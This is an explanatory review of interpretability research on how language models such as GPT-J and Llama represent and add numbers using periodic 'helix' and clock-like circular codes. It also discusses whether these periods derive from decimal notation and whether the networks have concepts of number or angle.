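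If each circle scores a candidate by the cosine of its distance from the combined angle, as in the Clock, and all four circles count equally, then 75 scores 4, while 74 and 76 score only 1.12. Among the other candidates below 100, 65 and 85 score highest, at 3.81, because they fall at the same point as 75 on every circle except the largest. An adder of this kind should therefore be wrong by ten much more often than by one.

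GPT-J's mistakes follow this pattern. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Its logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer also score highly. A slight general bias towards smaller numbers makes the lower one more likely.

Forgetting to carry also gives an answer that is ten too low, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J was making that mistake. If it were, its answers should be ten too low more often when the units add up to ten or more, as 7 and 8 do. They found no significant difference. The scheme in the table has no separate carrying step that could fail, since the angle on the largest circle moves from the sixties into the seventies just as it moves between any other numbers.

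Kantamneni and Tegmark also tried to find out why a model would use circles when a line is simpler. They fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, and it fit very closely (an R² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect). But when they added numbers by adding their positions on this line, they got the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Neighbouring numbers lie so close together on the line that tiny errors can change the answer. The researchers suggest that the circles protect against such errors, much as written digits are more reliable than a slide rule, but they call this evidence preliminary.

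### Does GPT-J use the helix?

Kantamneni and Tegmark used a variant of activation patching to test whether later layers depend on the helix. For 27 + 48, the method approximates GPT-J's vector for 27 with the helix formula, then replaces the vector for 31 with that approximation while the model computes 31 + 48. If the logit of 75 rises, the nine numbers in the formula preserve information that the model uses to add.

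They compared the helix with several alternatives. Inserting the actual vector gives a rough upper limit. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the nine directions in which the vectors vary most, whatever their meaning. A polynomial uses powers of the number up to the ninth. The table shows how much each method raised the correct answer's logit at the layer where that method worked best.

| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Circles without line | PCA | Polynomial |
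|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the actual vector, and the circles without the line achieve 82%. PCA, a strong baseline because it can pick up any structure, achieves 74%. Two controls make it unlikely that the helix formula succeeds just because it is flexible. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the rest, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix's directions from GPT-J's activity damaged addition about as much as removing the entire vector.

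PCA does better in the last three rows, so GPT-J's representation of numbers must contain something the helix leaves out. The last row is the most surprising, because solving x − a = 0 only requires the model to repeat a. On division by 5, the helix does no better than the polynomial, which has no periodic part. The helix is thus a good description of what GPT-J uses to add and subtract, but it doesn't fully capture how the model represents numbers.

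### From two helices to one

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers, a and b, to the last position, where the model produces the answer. There, MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 84% of the effect of all 448. Eleven of these twenty mainly carry the helices of a and b, five pass the helix of the sum to the output, and four do some of both.

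The best evidence for a helix of the sum comes from patching at the last position. At some layers, patching in a nine-number helix that depends only on a + b worked better than using a PCA with 27 directions. GPT-J could answer 80% of the test sums with all but about 1% of its neurons held at their average activity. The inputs to the remaining neurons also fit the helix account, since they rise and fall with a, b and a + b at the helix's four periods. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these inputs with values from a formula built on the helix, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

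Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, used a different method and found a similar division of labour in an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B. After each attention and MLP layer, they applied the model's final step to see which token it would produce at that point. Each of the two numbers being added was the top prediction after some attention layer in nearly half of the sums. Neither was among the top predictions after an MLP layer. With larger numbers, the correct answer appeared only around layers 35 to 40 of 44. GPT-2 XL, which adds badly, did not show this division between attention and MLP layers.

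In 64% of cases, the method detected only one of the two numbers. Baeumel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model treats addition like a function, with one number as the argument that changes the other. But their method detects only what the model's final step can already turn into a word or number, and they acknowledge that the second number must be present in a less explicit form. That form could be a position on a helix.

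It is still unknown how MLP layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J turn the helices of a and b into the helix of a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the layers use the trigonometric identities behind the Clock algorithm, but concede that they could not isolate this computation. Their claim that the models use the Clock algorithm therefore goes further than their evidence. The Pizza algorithm also computes the angle of the sum from the two angles, and they cite it as proof that even a one-layer network has many ways to do so.

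The case for the Clock is weakest for Llama, the best of the three models at addition. Patching with a helix of the sum had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified or additional method, perhaps because its MLP layers have a different design.

### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics?

Nikankin and colleagues had reached a very different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They held that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of certain answers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) builds on their method and lists the patterns. A neuron may respond when an input or the result lies in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder or contains certain digits, or when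 the two inputs are equal. For 27 + 48, one neuron might raise the scores of answers from 60 to 90, another those of odd answers and a third those of answers that end in 5. On this account, the model answers 75 because that number gets the highest total score, and no single neuron computes the sum.

Some of this disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that favours answers ending in 5 a remainder heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads the circle with period 10. Similarly, a neuron that favours answers from 60 to 90 might be responding to the upper part of a wave with period 100. GPT-J's frequent errors of ten are also consistent with both accounts, since a model with reliable heuristics for the last digit and weak ones for the range would make the same errors.

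The accounts conflict on other points. Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that the model forms a representation of the sum, which later layers use. A bag of heuristics doesn't need this intermediate step, and the patching results from GPT-J are evidence against a version of that account in which the step doesn't occur. But some heuristics don't fit the helix. A neuron that responds only when the inputs a and b are equal peaks where a − b is zero, while the formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to neurons has linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b, but no wave in a − b. They also note that Nikankin and colleagues had found neurons in a Llama model that looked unlike those in GPT-J.

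Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic give a third account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced the sum 36 + 59 through one of the company's Claude models and found two paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. If the first path narrows the answer to the nineties and the second gives a final 5, the answer must be 95. The rough path resembles the helix's line and largest circle, and the last-digit path resembles its circle with period 10. But the division into two paths doesn't show how either path gets its result. A network could find the last digit by adding angles, or it could have memorized the results for all hundred pairs of last digits.

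### Six months after August

Months seem like an ideal case for the Clock. Engels and colleagues had already shown that language models place weekdays and months on circles. On a circle of twelve months, August sits at 240 degrees. Adding six months, or 180 degrees, gives 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of February.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. The model does represent the months in a circle, but it doesn't use the circle for the addition.

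To find where the addition happens, the researchers looked for small sets of directions along which swapping activity between two prompts changes the answer as expected. At the last position in the text, they could swap the starting month with nearly 100% success just before the MLP of layer 18. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and they could swap the answer month instead. The results for weekdays, hours and plain sums were very similar, so layer 18 appears to combine the two inputs in all four tasks. At the last position, they found a reliable circle of months only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

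Transfers between tasks provide the strongest evidence. When Feucht and colleagues transferred activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February, and such transfers worked about as often as the model normally gets month questions right. In the other direction, activity from "six months after August" made the model answer a plain sum with 14, or sometimes 114. These reverse transfers gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases and never gave a month. Sums of 9 and 21 remained distinct, although both lead to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve.

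This also explains some of Llama's mistakes. It often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". For 63% of the month questions it got wrong, the transfer still produced the correct sum, such as 30, so the addition had worked but the conversion into a month had failed.

The addition itself does involve circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to find features with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. By changing the activity along these features' directions, they could steer the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, which were not in the probes' training data. However, they had to amplify the features tenfold, which suggests the features don't fully control the answer.

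The model relies heavily on 28 neurons to add, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in layer 18. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The model also uses 16 of the 28 for questions about months and 15 for questions about weekdays.

These neurons fill part of the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left. Each neuron in Llama's MLP layers multiplies two signals, and combining two numbers on a circle requires multiplying. One neuron with period 5 gets its first signal when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Its output adds a small arrow to the circle with period 5. The arrows from all the neurons with that period add up to one that points to the sum's remainder. This neuron alone is a heuristic, but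 the group computes an angle. The two numbers are less neatly separated in plain sums, where both signals of every neuron respond to both numbers. Feucht and colleagues also don't give a derivation from the weights like the one Yip and colleagues found for small networks.

A circular representation is therefore weak evidence for a circular computation. A researcher who had found only the circle of months could easily have concluded that Llama adds months by rotating around a circle with twelve positions. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and questions that count forwards in time, and they leave open how Llama converts 14 to February.

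### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Calculations with months use the same neurons as plain sums. Naganna and colleagues tested whether three small Llama models, with one to eight billion weights, also use the same neurons for a sum written as an equation, a word problem or a line of Python code. For each format, they ranked the MLP neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. The rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer.

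The shared neurons matter for the result. With the other MLP neurons in these layers held at their average activity, about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough for nearly normal performance in addition. Disabling the shared neurons harmed performance quickly, while disabling equally many random neurons did little. (The attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact.)

A model sometimes solves an arithmetic problem in one format and fails on the same problem in another. Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

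The experiment gives stronger evidence that the circuit is shared than it does about why the model fails. These neurons sit around the layers where a probe can first read the answer, and most of the common labels in the addition data describe the result rather than the inputs, so copying the neurons' activity may just copy the right answer. The mistake could have happened earlier, for example if attention heads passed on the wrong number.

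The neurons also don't respond in exactly the same way in every format. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons had the same heuristic labels in all three formats. On a scale from 0 to 1, the labels of any two formats overlapped by 0.83 on average, so many of the mismatches were partial. Across all four arithmetic operations, only 30.6% matched exactly.

### Where carries come back

GPT-J can add without carrying because it produces a two-digit or three-digit answer as one token. Many newer models write numbers one digit at a time from the left, so they have to account for carries from digits they haven't written yet.

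In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, adds three ten-digit numbers. In a shorter sum, 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5. The tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, which contribute 1.4 and 0.11 hundreds. Wen and colleagues call their total, 1.51, the carry potential. Its whole part, 1, is the carry into the hundreds column, so the first digit of the answer, 651, is 5 + 1 = 6.

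They propose that the model estimates this continuous quantity with some noise and then rounds it down. If so, mistakes should be common when the potential is close to a whole number, where a small error changes the carry, and rare when it is near 1.5. The error rates followed this pattern. A model of the noise with a typical error of 0.05 explained 80% of the variation. Most of the wrong digits were off by one.

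To find the source of the model's errors, Wen and colleagues built a method that corrects its digits, using probes to read the column sum and the carry potential from its activity. The method got 86.7% of the digits right. Using the true column sum instead of the probe's reading raised this to 90.5%, and using the true carry raised it to 96.0%. The carry seems to cause most of the errors. Pushing the activity toward a higher carry also changed the digit, more easily when the carry potential was near a whole number. But these experiments mainly concern the last layer, where the model has nearly chosen its digit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that does the adding.

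Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found that a tiny transformer represented carries as angles on a circle. They trained the network, which has 4.8 million weights, to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. The best of three runs got 89% of the products right with a space between the digits, compared with 1% in a single run without spaces. The space before each digit of the answer gives the network a position where it can prepare that digit, and the carry appears at that position.

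Activation patching showed that the network uses this information. For one middle column, replacing the activity at the space late in the network changed the digit to match the other carry in 84% of cases. In some other columns, the carry first appeared at a neighbouring position. The paired examples had matching column sums, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ring holds the carry or the column's total including the carry. Satariyan and colleagues also don't know how the network computes the angle. They see no conflict with the bag of heuristics, because large pretrained models never had to learn from a format that gives each carry its own place.

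### What is known about newer models

The evidence for the helix comes from models released between 2021 and 2024. Later papers by Feucht and colleagues and by Naganna and colleagues used Llama models from 2024, and one by Baeumel and colleagues used models from 2019 and 2022. Kantamneni and Tegmark expected other models to differ. A model that receives each digit as a separate token has to assemble the digits into a number first, and models of other sizes might learn other methods.

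In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent model, Gemma4-12B-it, on addition and subtraction problems given as text and as images. For each combination of operation and format, they searched for 22 directions along which swapping in activity from another problem makes the model give that problem's answer. They kept only the 11 that best matched Fourier features. These recovered 23% of the full effect in Gemma, compared with 84% in the older Llama-3.1-8B, so circles explain much less of the newer model's answers.

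Gemma may still use circles to add. Juan and colleagues measured it at layer 43 of 48, when the answer was almost ready, and did not trace how the model had combined the two numbers. Gemma also writes its answers digit by digit, while Llama writes them as single tokens, so some of the difference may come from how the models prepare their output.

The researchers found signs that Gemma prepares later digits in advance. Nine of the 22 directions mainly control the digit that Gemma is about to write, and the other thirteen hold information about the whole number for later. In one test, the researchers used many pairs of problems whose answers share a first digit, such as 52 and 57. They combined the values of the nine directions from the first problem with the values of the thirteen from the second. Gemma still wrote the shared first digit. When the researchers had it continue from that digit,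 its most likely next digit came from the second answer (the 7 in 57) in 77.6% of cases. A second recent model, Ministral-3-14B, showed the same division between the current digit and the rest of the number.

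## Did the models invent the circular code, or take it from decimal numerals?

The clearest circles in GPT-J and Llama have periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the larger ones have periods such as 100. Sums are the same in any base, so addition doesn't explain these periods. Decimal numerals could, because their last digit repeats every ten numbers and shows whether a number is even or a multiple of five. The models learned from text full of decimal numerals, so their circles may just be digits in a less familiar form.

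### A digit as a set of waves

A common way to write a digit for a computer is a list of ten entries, one for each possible digit, with a single 1 and nine 0s. For 7, the 1 stands in the place reserved for 7. The discrete Fourier transform converts this list into waves without losing anything. If the digit is d, the entry for any digit j equals

$$\frac{1}{10}\left[1+2\cos\frac{2\pi(d-j)}{10}+2\cos\frac{2\pi(d-j)}{5}+2\cos\frac{2\pi(d-j)}{10/3}+2\cos\frac{2\pi(d-j)}{5/2}+\cos\frac{2\pi(d-j)}{2}\right]$$

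which is 1 when j = d and 0 for the other nine digits. The waves have periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, and there is also a constant. The first four waves each need a circle, with two coordinates. The wave with period 2 needs only one coordinate, because its sine is zero at every whole number. With the constant, that makes ten numbers in place of the original ten.

The table shows the conversion for the digit 7. The last three columns show what each part contributes to the entries for 7, 8 and 9.

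| Part | Angle of 7 | Entry for 7 | Entry for 8 | Entry for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 2 | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| Period 5 | 144° | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 |
| Period 10/3 | 36° | 2 | −0.62 | −1.62 |
| Period 5/2 | 288° | 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 |
| Period 2 | 180° | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum divided by 10 | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any other property that depends only on the last digit can be broken down into the same waves, with different strengths. So if a model merely kept a separate slot for each last digit, a researcher who searched its activity for waves would find periods of 10, 5 and 2.

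Kantamneni and Tegmark come close to this point in their conclusion, where they describe decimal digits as a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on. The equivalence is exact for the units digit but looser for the tens digit. On GPT-J's largest circle, 70 sits at 252 degrees and 79 at 284.4, so the point moves 3.6 degrees with each number. The tens digit stays at 7 from 70 to 79 and then jumps to 8, and reproducing that jump takes many more waves, with periods of 50, 33⅓, 25 and so on.

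Two codes with the same information can still require different amounts of work. Finding the last digit of 7 + 8 from two ten-entry lists takes a hundred products in general, one for each pair of digits. If the digits are coded as waves, the trigonometric identities behind the Clock need 17 products, four for each of the four circles and one for the wave with period 2. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J leaves out the periods 10/3 and 5/2, which makes little difference. If the waves with periods 10, 5 and 2 count equally, a 7 coded this way scores 3 when compared with itself and at most 0.5 when compared with any other digit.

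### One circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) first examined the errors Llama 3 8B made on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the right answer is 833, such a model is more likely to produce 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. A model that represented numbers as points on a line, with some noise, would more often be off by a small amount.

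Levy and Geva then trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using the numbers up to 2,000. Each probe looked for one decimal digit as a point on a circle with ten places. Together the probes recovered every digit of an unseen number in 91% of cases for Llama and 92% for Mistral. In most other bases, the same method succeeded in no more than about 20% of cases, and a probe that placed the whole number on a single circle succeeded in less than 1%. Mistral receives each digit as a separate token, so a digit code is expected. Llama receives 375 as one symbol that contains no digits, so it must have learned from the surrounding text that 375 has something in common with 325 and 378.

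To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle while the model worked on "375 + 0 =". Moving the tens digit, for example, should turn the 7 into a 2 and change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that the low rate of exact success means the model may also represent the number in other ways. They presume that base ten comes from the training data, but did not test this.

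### The same periods without a model

There was already some evidence that the circles come from text. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* also reports that models trained on addition from scratch were less accurate than pre-trained ones, unless they were given the pre-trained vectors for numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found these vectors highly consistent across language models.

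To find the source of the shared pattern, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, searched the vectors that many models assign to the numbers below 1,000 for spikes, which are periods where the repeating pattern is much stronger than at neighbouring periods. They found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 and in language models with other architectures, such as Mamba. The same spikes appeared in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, and in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no model. The spikes probably arise because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 49 or 203.

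A spike could therefore reflect only the popularity of round numbers. Fu and colleagues used linear probes to check whether a number's vector also reveals its remainder, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect classification. A transformer with about 300 million weights, trained on web text, scored 96 for telling odd from even and 85 for the last digit. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network (one that reads text in order and updates a memory as it goes), scored 95 and 78. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance for every remainder, even though its signal at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. The raw counts also stayed at chance.

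Fu and colleagues proved that this combination is possible. Sort the numbers by last digit and average the vectors in each of the ten groups. The total strength of the waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2 is proportional to the spread of these ten averages. If the strength is zero, the averages coincide and no linear probe can beat guessing, so some strength at these periods is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because the numbers within each group may be scattered so widely that the groups overlap. Their proof uses vectors with a single coordinate:

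$$e(n)=A\,r+B\,m$$

Here r is the last digit of n and m is the number of complete tens, so 17 has r = 7 and m = 1. In one of their illustrations, A is 5. With B = 0.03, 7 sits at 35, 17 at 35.03 and 997 at 37.97, while 8 sits at 40. All the numbers that end in 7 lie together, and a linear classifier can pick them out. With B = 31, 7 is still at 35, but 17 moves to 66, and the nearest neighbour of 7 is 11, at 36. The best linear classifier then gets about 11% of last digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. The waves at period 10 are exactly as strong as before, because B moves all ten averages by the same amount.

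Similarly, the LSTM's groups had distinct averages, but the researchers' measure of separation, which accounts for the scatter within each group, was about a hundred times lower than for the transformer. When Fu and colleagues added each layer's input back to its output, as transformers do, the LSTM's scores rose from chance to 85 for odd and even and 39 for the last digit.

Fu and colleagues call it unreliable to infer modular structure from spikes in a spectrum, and they list Nanda and colleagues among the researchers who did so. The warning is fair when the spectrum is the only evidence. But the evidence for the Clock and the helix also comes from removing or replacing parts of a network's activity, and the theorem doesn't apply to those results.

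### What makes a remainder readable

Since counts alone produce spikes, something else in the text must group the numbers by remainder. Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on the same text with different restrictions or alterations. The probe scores changed across these runs, but the spikes hardly did.

| Training condition | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers within reach of each other | 77.2 |
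| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers within reach of each other | 53.0 |
| No other number within reach | 45.0 |
| Context limited to two tokens | 40.6 |
| Number sequences swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | chance |

In the last condition, the researchers replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random, keeping each number's overall frequency the same. So 50 was still more common than 49, but neither had any connection with the words and numbers around it. The spikes remained, but the score fell to chance. The other rows show that the missing information comes partly from the words near a number and partly from other numbers in the same passage.

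When Fu and colleagues trained both models further on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the one that had seen unaltered text learned much faster than the one that had seen random numbers. This doesn't show how much readable remainders helped, because randomizing the numbers also removes everything else that text could teach a model about them.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how contexts can produce a circle. Its clearest case is the months. How often two months occur near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them, so April and June appear together about as often as September and November. In a twelve-by-twelve table of these frequencies, adjusted for how common each month is, each row is the row above shifted by one place. The basic patterns of any such table are sines and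 cosines, and simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec build their vectors from the strongest patterns. For months, the strongest wave goes through one cycle per year, which puts the months on a circle in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues proved this for word embeddings and found matching shapes in large language models.

The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months from statistics for the English Wikipedia, and the resulting vectors still formed a circle in calendar order. Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse, so the rest of the vocabulary contains enough information to recover the order of the months.

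Their experiments cover months, historical years and places, but not numerals. They found that how often two years co-occur falls off smoothly with the time between them. This produces a curve dominated by slow waves, with no reason for years ten apart to resemble each other. To explain a spike at period 10 in numerals, the theory needs some further regularity, for instance that numbers ten apart tend to appear in similar contexts. The results of Fu and colleagues suggest that text contains such regularities, but don't identify them.

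The theory does help explain why Llama represents months on a circle even though, as Feucht and colleagues found, it doesn't use that circle to add them. If the circle comes from the statistics of text, it can exist without being used in any calculation.

### Training on sums alone

A model can also acquire readable remainders without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. Each token in the answer wraps around at 1,000. If the last tokens are 700 and 800, the answer ends in 500 and a 1 is carried to the next token. The transformers used the same vectors to read numbers and to score their answers, so training them to get these remainders right directly shaped the vectors. The transformers developed sharp spikes, and probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

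When every number and answer fitted into one token, no answer wrapped around. In that setting, the spectrum changed with the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the random starting point, and the probes stayed near chance. With six-digit sums, the researchers could read remainders from three-digit tokens but not from a vocabulary in which most numbers were single tokens.

Changing the base was the most direct test of whether notation mattered. Networks that Fu and colleagues trained on base-10 sums represented remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, the probes could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary places and the probes did no better than guessing. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, since 10 and 15 split into factors that share no divisor other than 1 (2 × 5 and 3 × 5) and 16 does not.

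The result for base 15 is strong evidence that the periods come from the numerals. In base 16, the last digit still shows whether a number is odd or even, so the network could have used a period of 2, but it didn't. It seems that the numeral system determines which periods are useful and training determines whether a network uses any of them.

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 was given no numerals. Its five frequencies correspond to periods between about 2.2 and 8.1, none of which has a role in decimal notation. A network can therefore develop a circular code without base ten. But the wrapping was already in the task the researchers chose, since addition modulo 113 returns to 0 after 112. Decimal notation also builds wrapping into ordinary addition, because each column starts again at 0 after 9.

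### Borrowed periods, learned use

The circular code may be human notation in another coordinate system. This explanation is very well supported for the periods. Llama uses periods of 2, 5 and 10 even for months, where 12 would be the natural choice. Feucht and colleagues also found that the model could not do explicit sums modulo 7, 12 or 24. A number's last digit already determines its remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, so someone who learned that a model tracks these remainders would learn nothing new about numbers.

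A stronger version of this reading holds that the waves are only the researchers' way of describing digits. Because the conversion is exact, no probe for the last digit can refute this. The responses of individual neurons are better evidence. If Llama worked with a slot for each digit, we would expect neurons that respond to single digits. Feucht and colleagues found instead that the 28 neurons Llama uses to add fall into separate clusters, one for each period. A neuron in the cluster for period 5 responds the same way to 2 and 7, which we would expect of a wave but not of a digit slot. GPT-J's largest circle also differs from written digits, since it changes smoothly where the tens digit jumps.

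These findings favour the other reading, that the models took the periods from decimal numerals but developed their own way of using them. Numerals in text don't specify that 7 should sit at 252 degrees, or that a sum should correspond to a combined angle. The random-number experiment also supports this reading, because the popularity of round numbers was enough to produce the spikes but not usable groups. However, the models' method is not entirely independent of human writing, since the groups also come from regularities in what people write, and nobody has shown exactly how GPT-J combines two helices into one.

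Some remainders in larger models are harder to attribute to decimal notation. A number's remainder after division by 7 can't be determined from any fixed number of its final digits. When Fu and colleagues probed eight pre-trained models for this remainder, seven scored close to chance, including Llama-3-8B. DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest with 671 billion weights, scored 84.4, and 92.0 for remainders after division by 9. Its number vectors must contain more than the decimal periods, although a probe can't show whether the model uses the extra information to calculate.

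## Does a model that runs the algorithm have the concepts that describe it?

Researchers explain the Clock in terms of angles, sines and full turns, but the network that runs it may not have any of these concepts. For comparison, an astronomer needs equations to predict where Mars will be, but the planet moves as Newton's law of gravitation requires without solving any equations or containing anything that represents its distance from the Sun.

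A spacecraft on its way to Mars, by contrast, has a computer that stores a number for the angle between the craft and a reference star, and fires the thrusters accordingly. If the number is wrong, the craft points the wrong way. The computer therefore represents an angle, though few people would say it has the concept of one. The astronomer does have the concept, since she can apply it to orbits, door hinges and slices of cake, and can explain why no triangle has two right angles.

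The sines and cosines might describe an adding network only from outside, as Newton's law describes the motion of Mars without Mars representing the law. Or they might describe something the network represents, as a spacecraft's computer represents the craft's angle. Even then, the network could represent that thing without having an astronomer's concept of it.

### What the circles represent

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, made information, use and the possibility of error the conditions for representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a similar account, in which a state R represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R is part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour. Yetman claims that these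 four conditions are sufficient together, but does not claim that each is necessary.

The first condition is easy to meet. Yetman measures information by how much R reduces uncertainty about z:

$$I(R,z)=H(z)-H(z\mid R)$$

Here H(z) is the average surprise at learning the value of z, and H(z|R) is the surprise that remains for someone who already knows R. For a number drawn at random from 0 to 112, H(z) is about 6.8 bits. An ideal circle of the kind Nanda and colleagues found gives each of these numbers its own position, so the position carries all 6.8 bits. But the speed of Mars also carries information about its distance from the Sun, because Mars moves faster when it is closer.

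The other conditions exclude Mars, which neither has nor uses an internal stand-in for the distance. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto whose owner can use it only to soak up spilled milk. The map still carries information about the streets, but its owner can't exploit that information. The adding network exploits the places on its circles. Its answers get worse when researchers remove the circles, and it correctly answers sums it never saw in training, whereas, as Yetman points out, a table of products up to 12 × 12 can't supply 13 × 12.

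Harding and Yetman disagree about whether a state must be capable of error to count as a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* why a theory of representation has to treat error carefully. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict sense, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. If representing were only this, no state could represent something falsely. Yetman accepts that representations can be wrong but doesn't require that they can be. Whether a map helps or misleads depends on how it is used as well as on its accuracy. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right will serve a driver who stays on them, and a perfect map will mislead anyone who consistently holds it the wrong way round.

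The network should pass both tests. If a researcher overwrote its coordinates for the sum of 55 and 71 with those for the sum of 55 and 72, the network should output 14 instead of 13, and the coordinates would misrepresent the sum. So there is a good case that the network represents numbers.

The case that the model represents angles is much weaker. In the network that Nanda and colleagues examined, the number 55 sits at 293 degrees on the circle with frequency 14 and at 13 degrees on the circle with frequency 35. If these positions were meant to describe a single angle belonging to 55, at least one would be wrong, but both can be correct encodings of the number 55.

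The structure of the circles fits both readings equally well, because adding modulo 113 and turning a dial with 113 marks have the same structure. The training task is a better guide. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites an argument by Mollo and Millière that training gives a network's internal states their functions, because it selects states for their effects. If so, the function of these coordinates is to track numbers, since training rewarded correct sums and no angles appear in the inputs or outputs. The angle is part of the notation, just as a calculator that stores numbers in binary represents the numbers without needing to represent the idea of a power of two.

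### Does it have the concept of an angle?

Philosophers usually set stricter conditions for having a concept than for having a representation. Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G they have an idea of, and that b is F, for any other thing b they can think about. A person who can think that this door is open at a right angle, but can't wonder whether another door is, doesn't have the concept of a right angle.

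The Clock network falls far short of this for angles. It can combine two angles and compare the result with the angle of each candidate answer, but it can't determine whether one angle is larger than another or apply an angle to anything except a number.

The network does better with numbers, because it can combine any number with any other. But it can only add them. Someone who understood addition could also say what to add to 55 to get 13, or whether the order of the numbers matters. Nobody can ask the network these questions, because its input is always two numbers and an equals sign.

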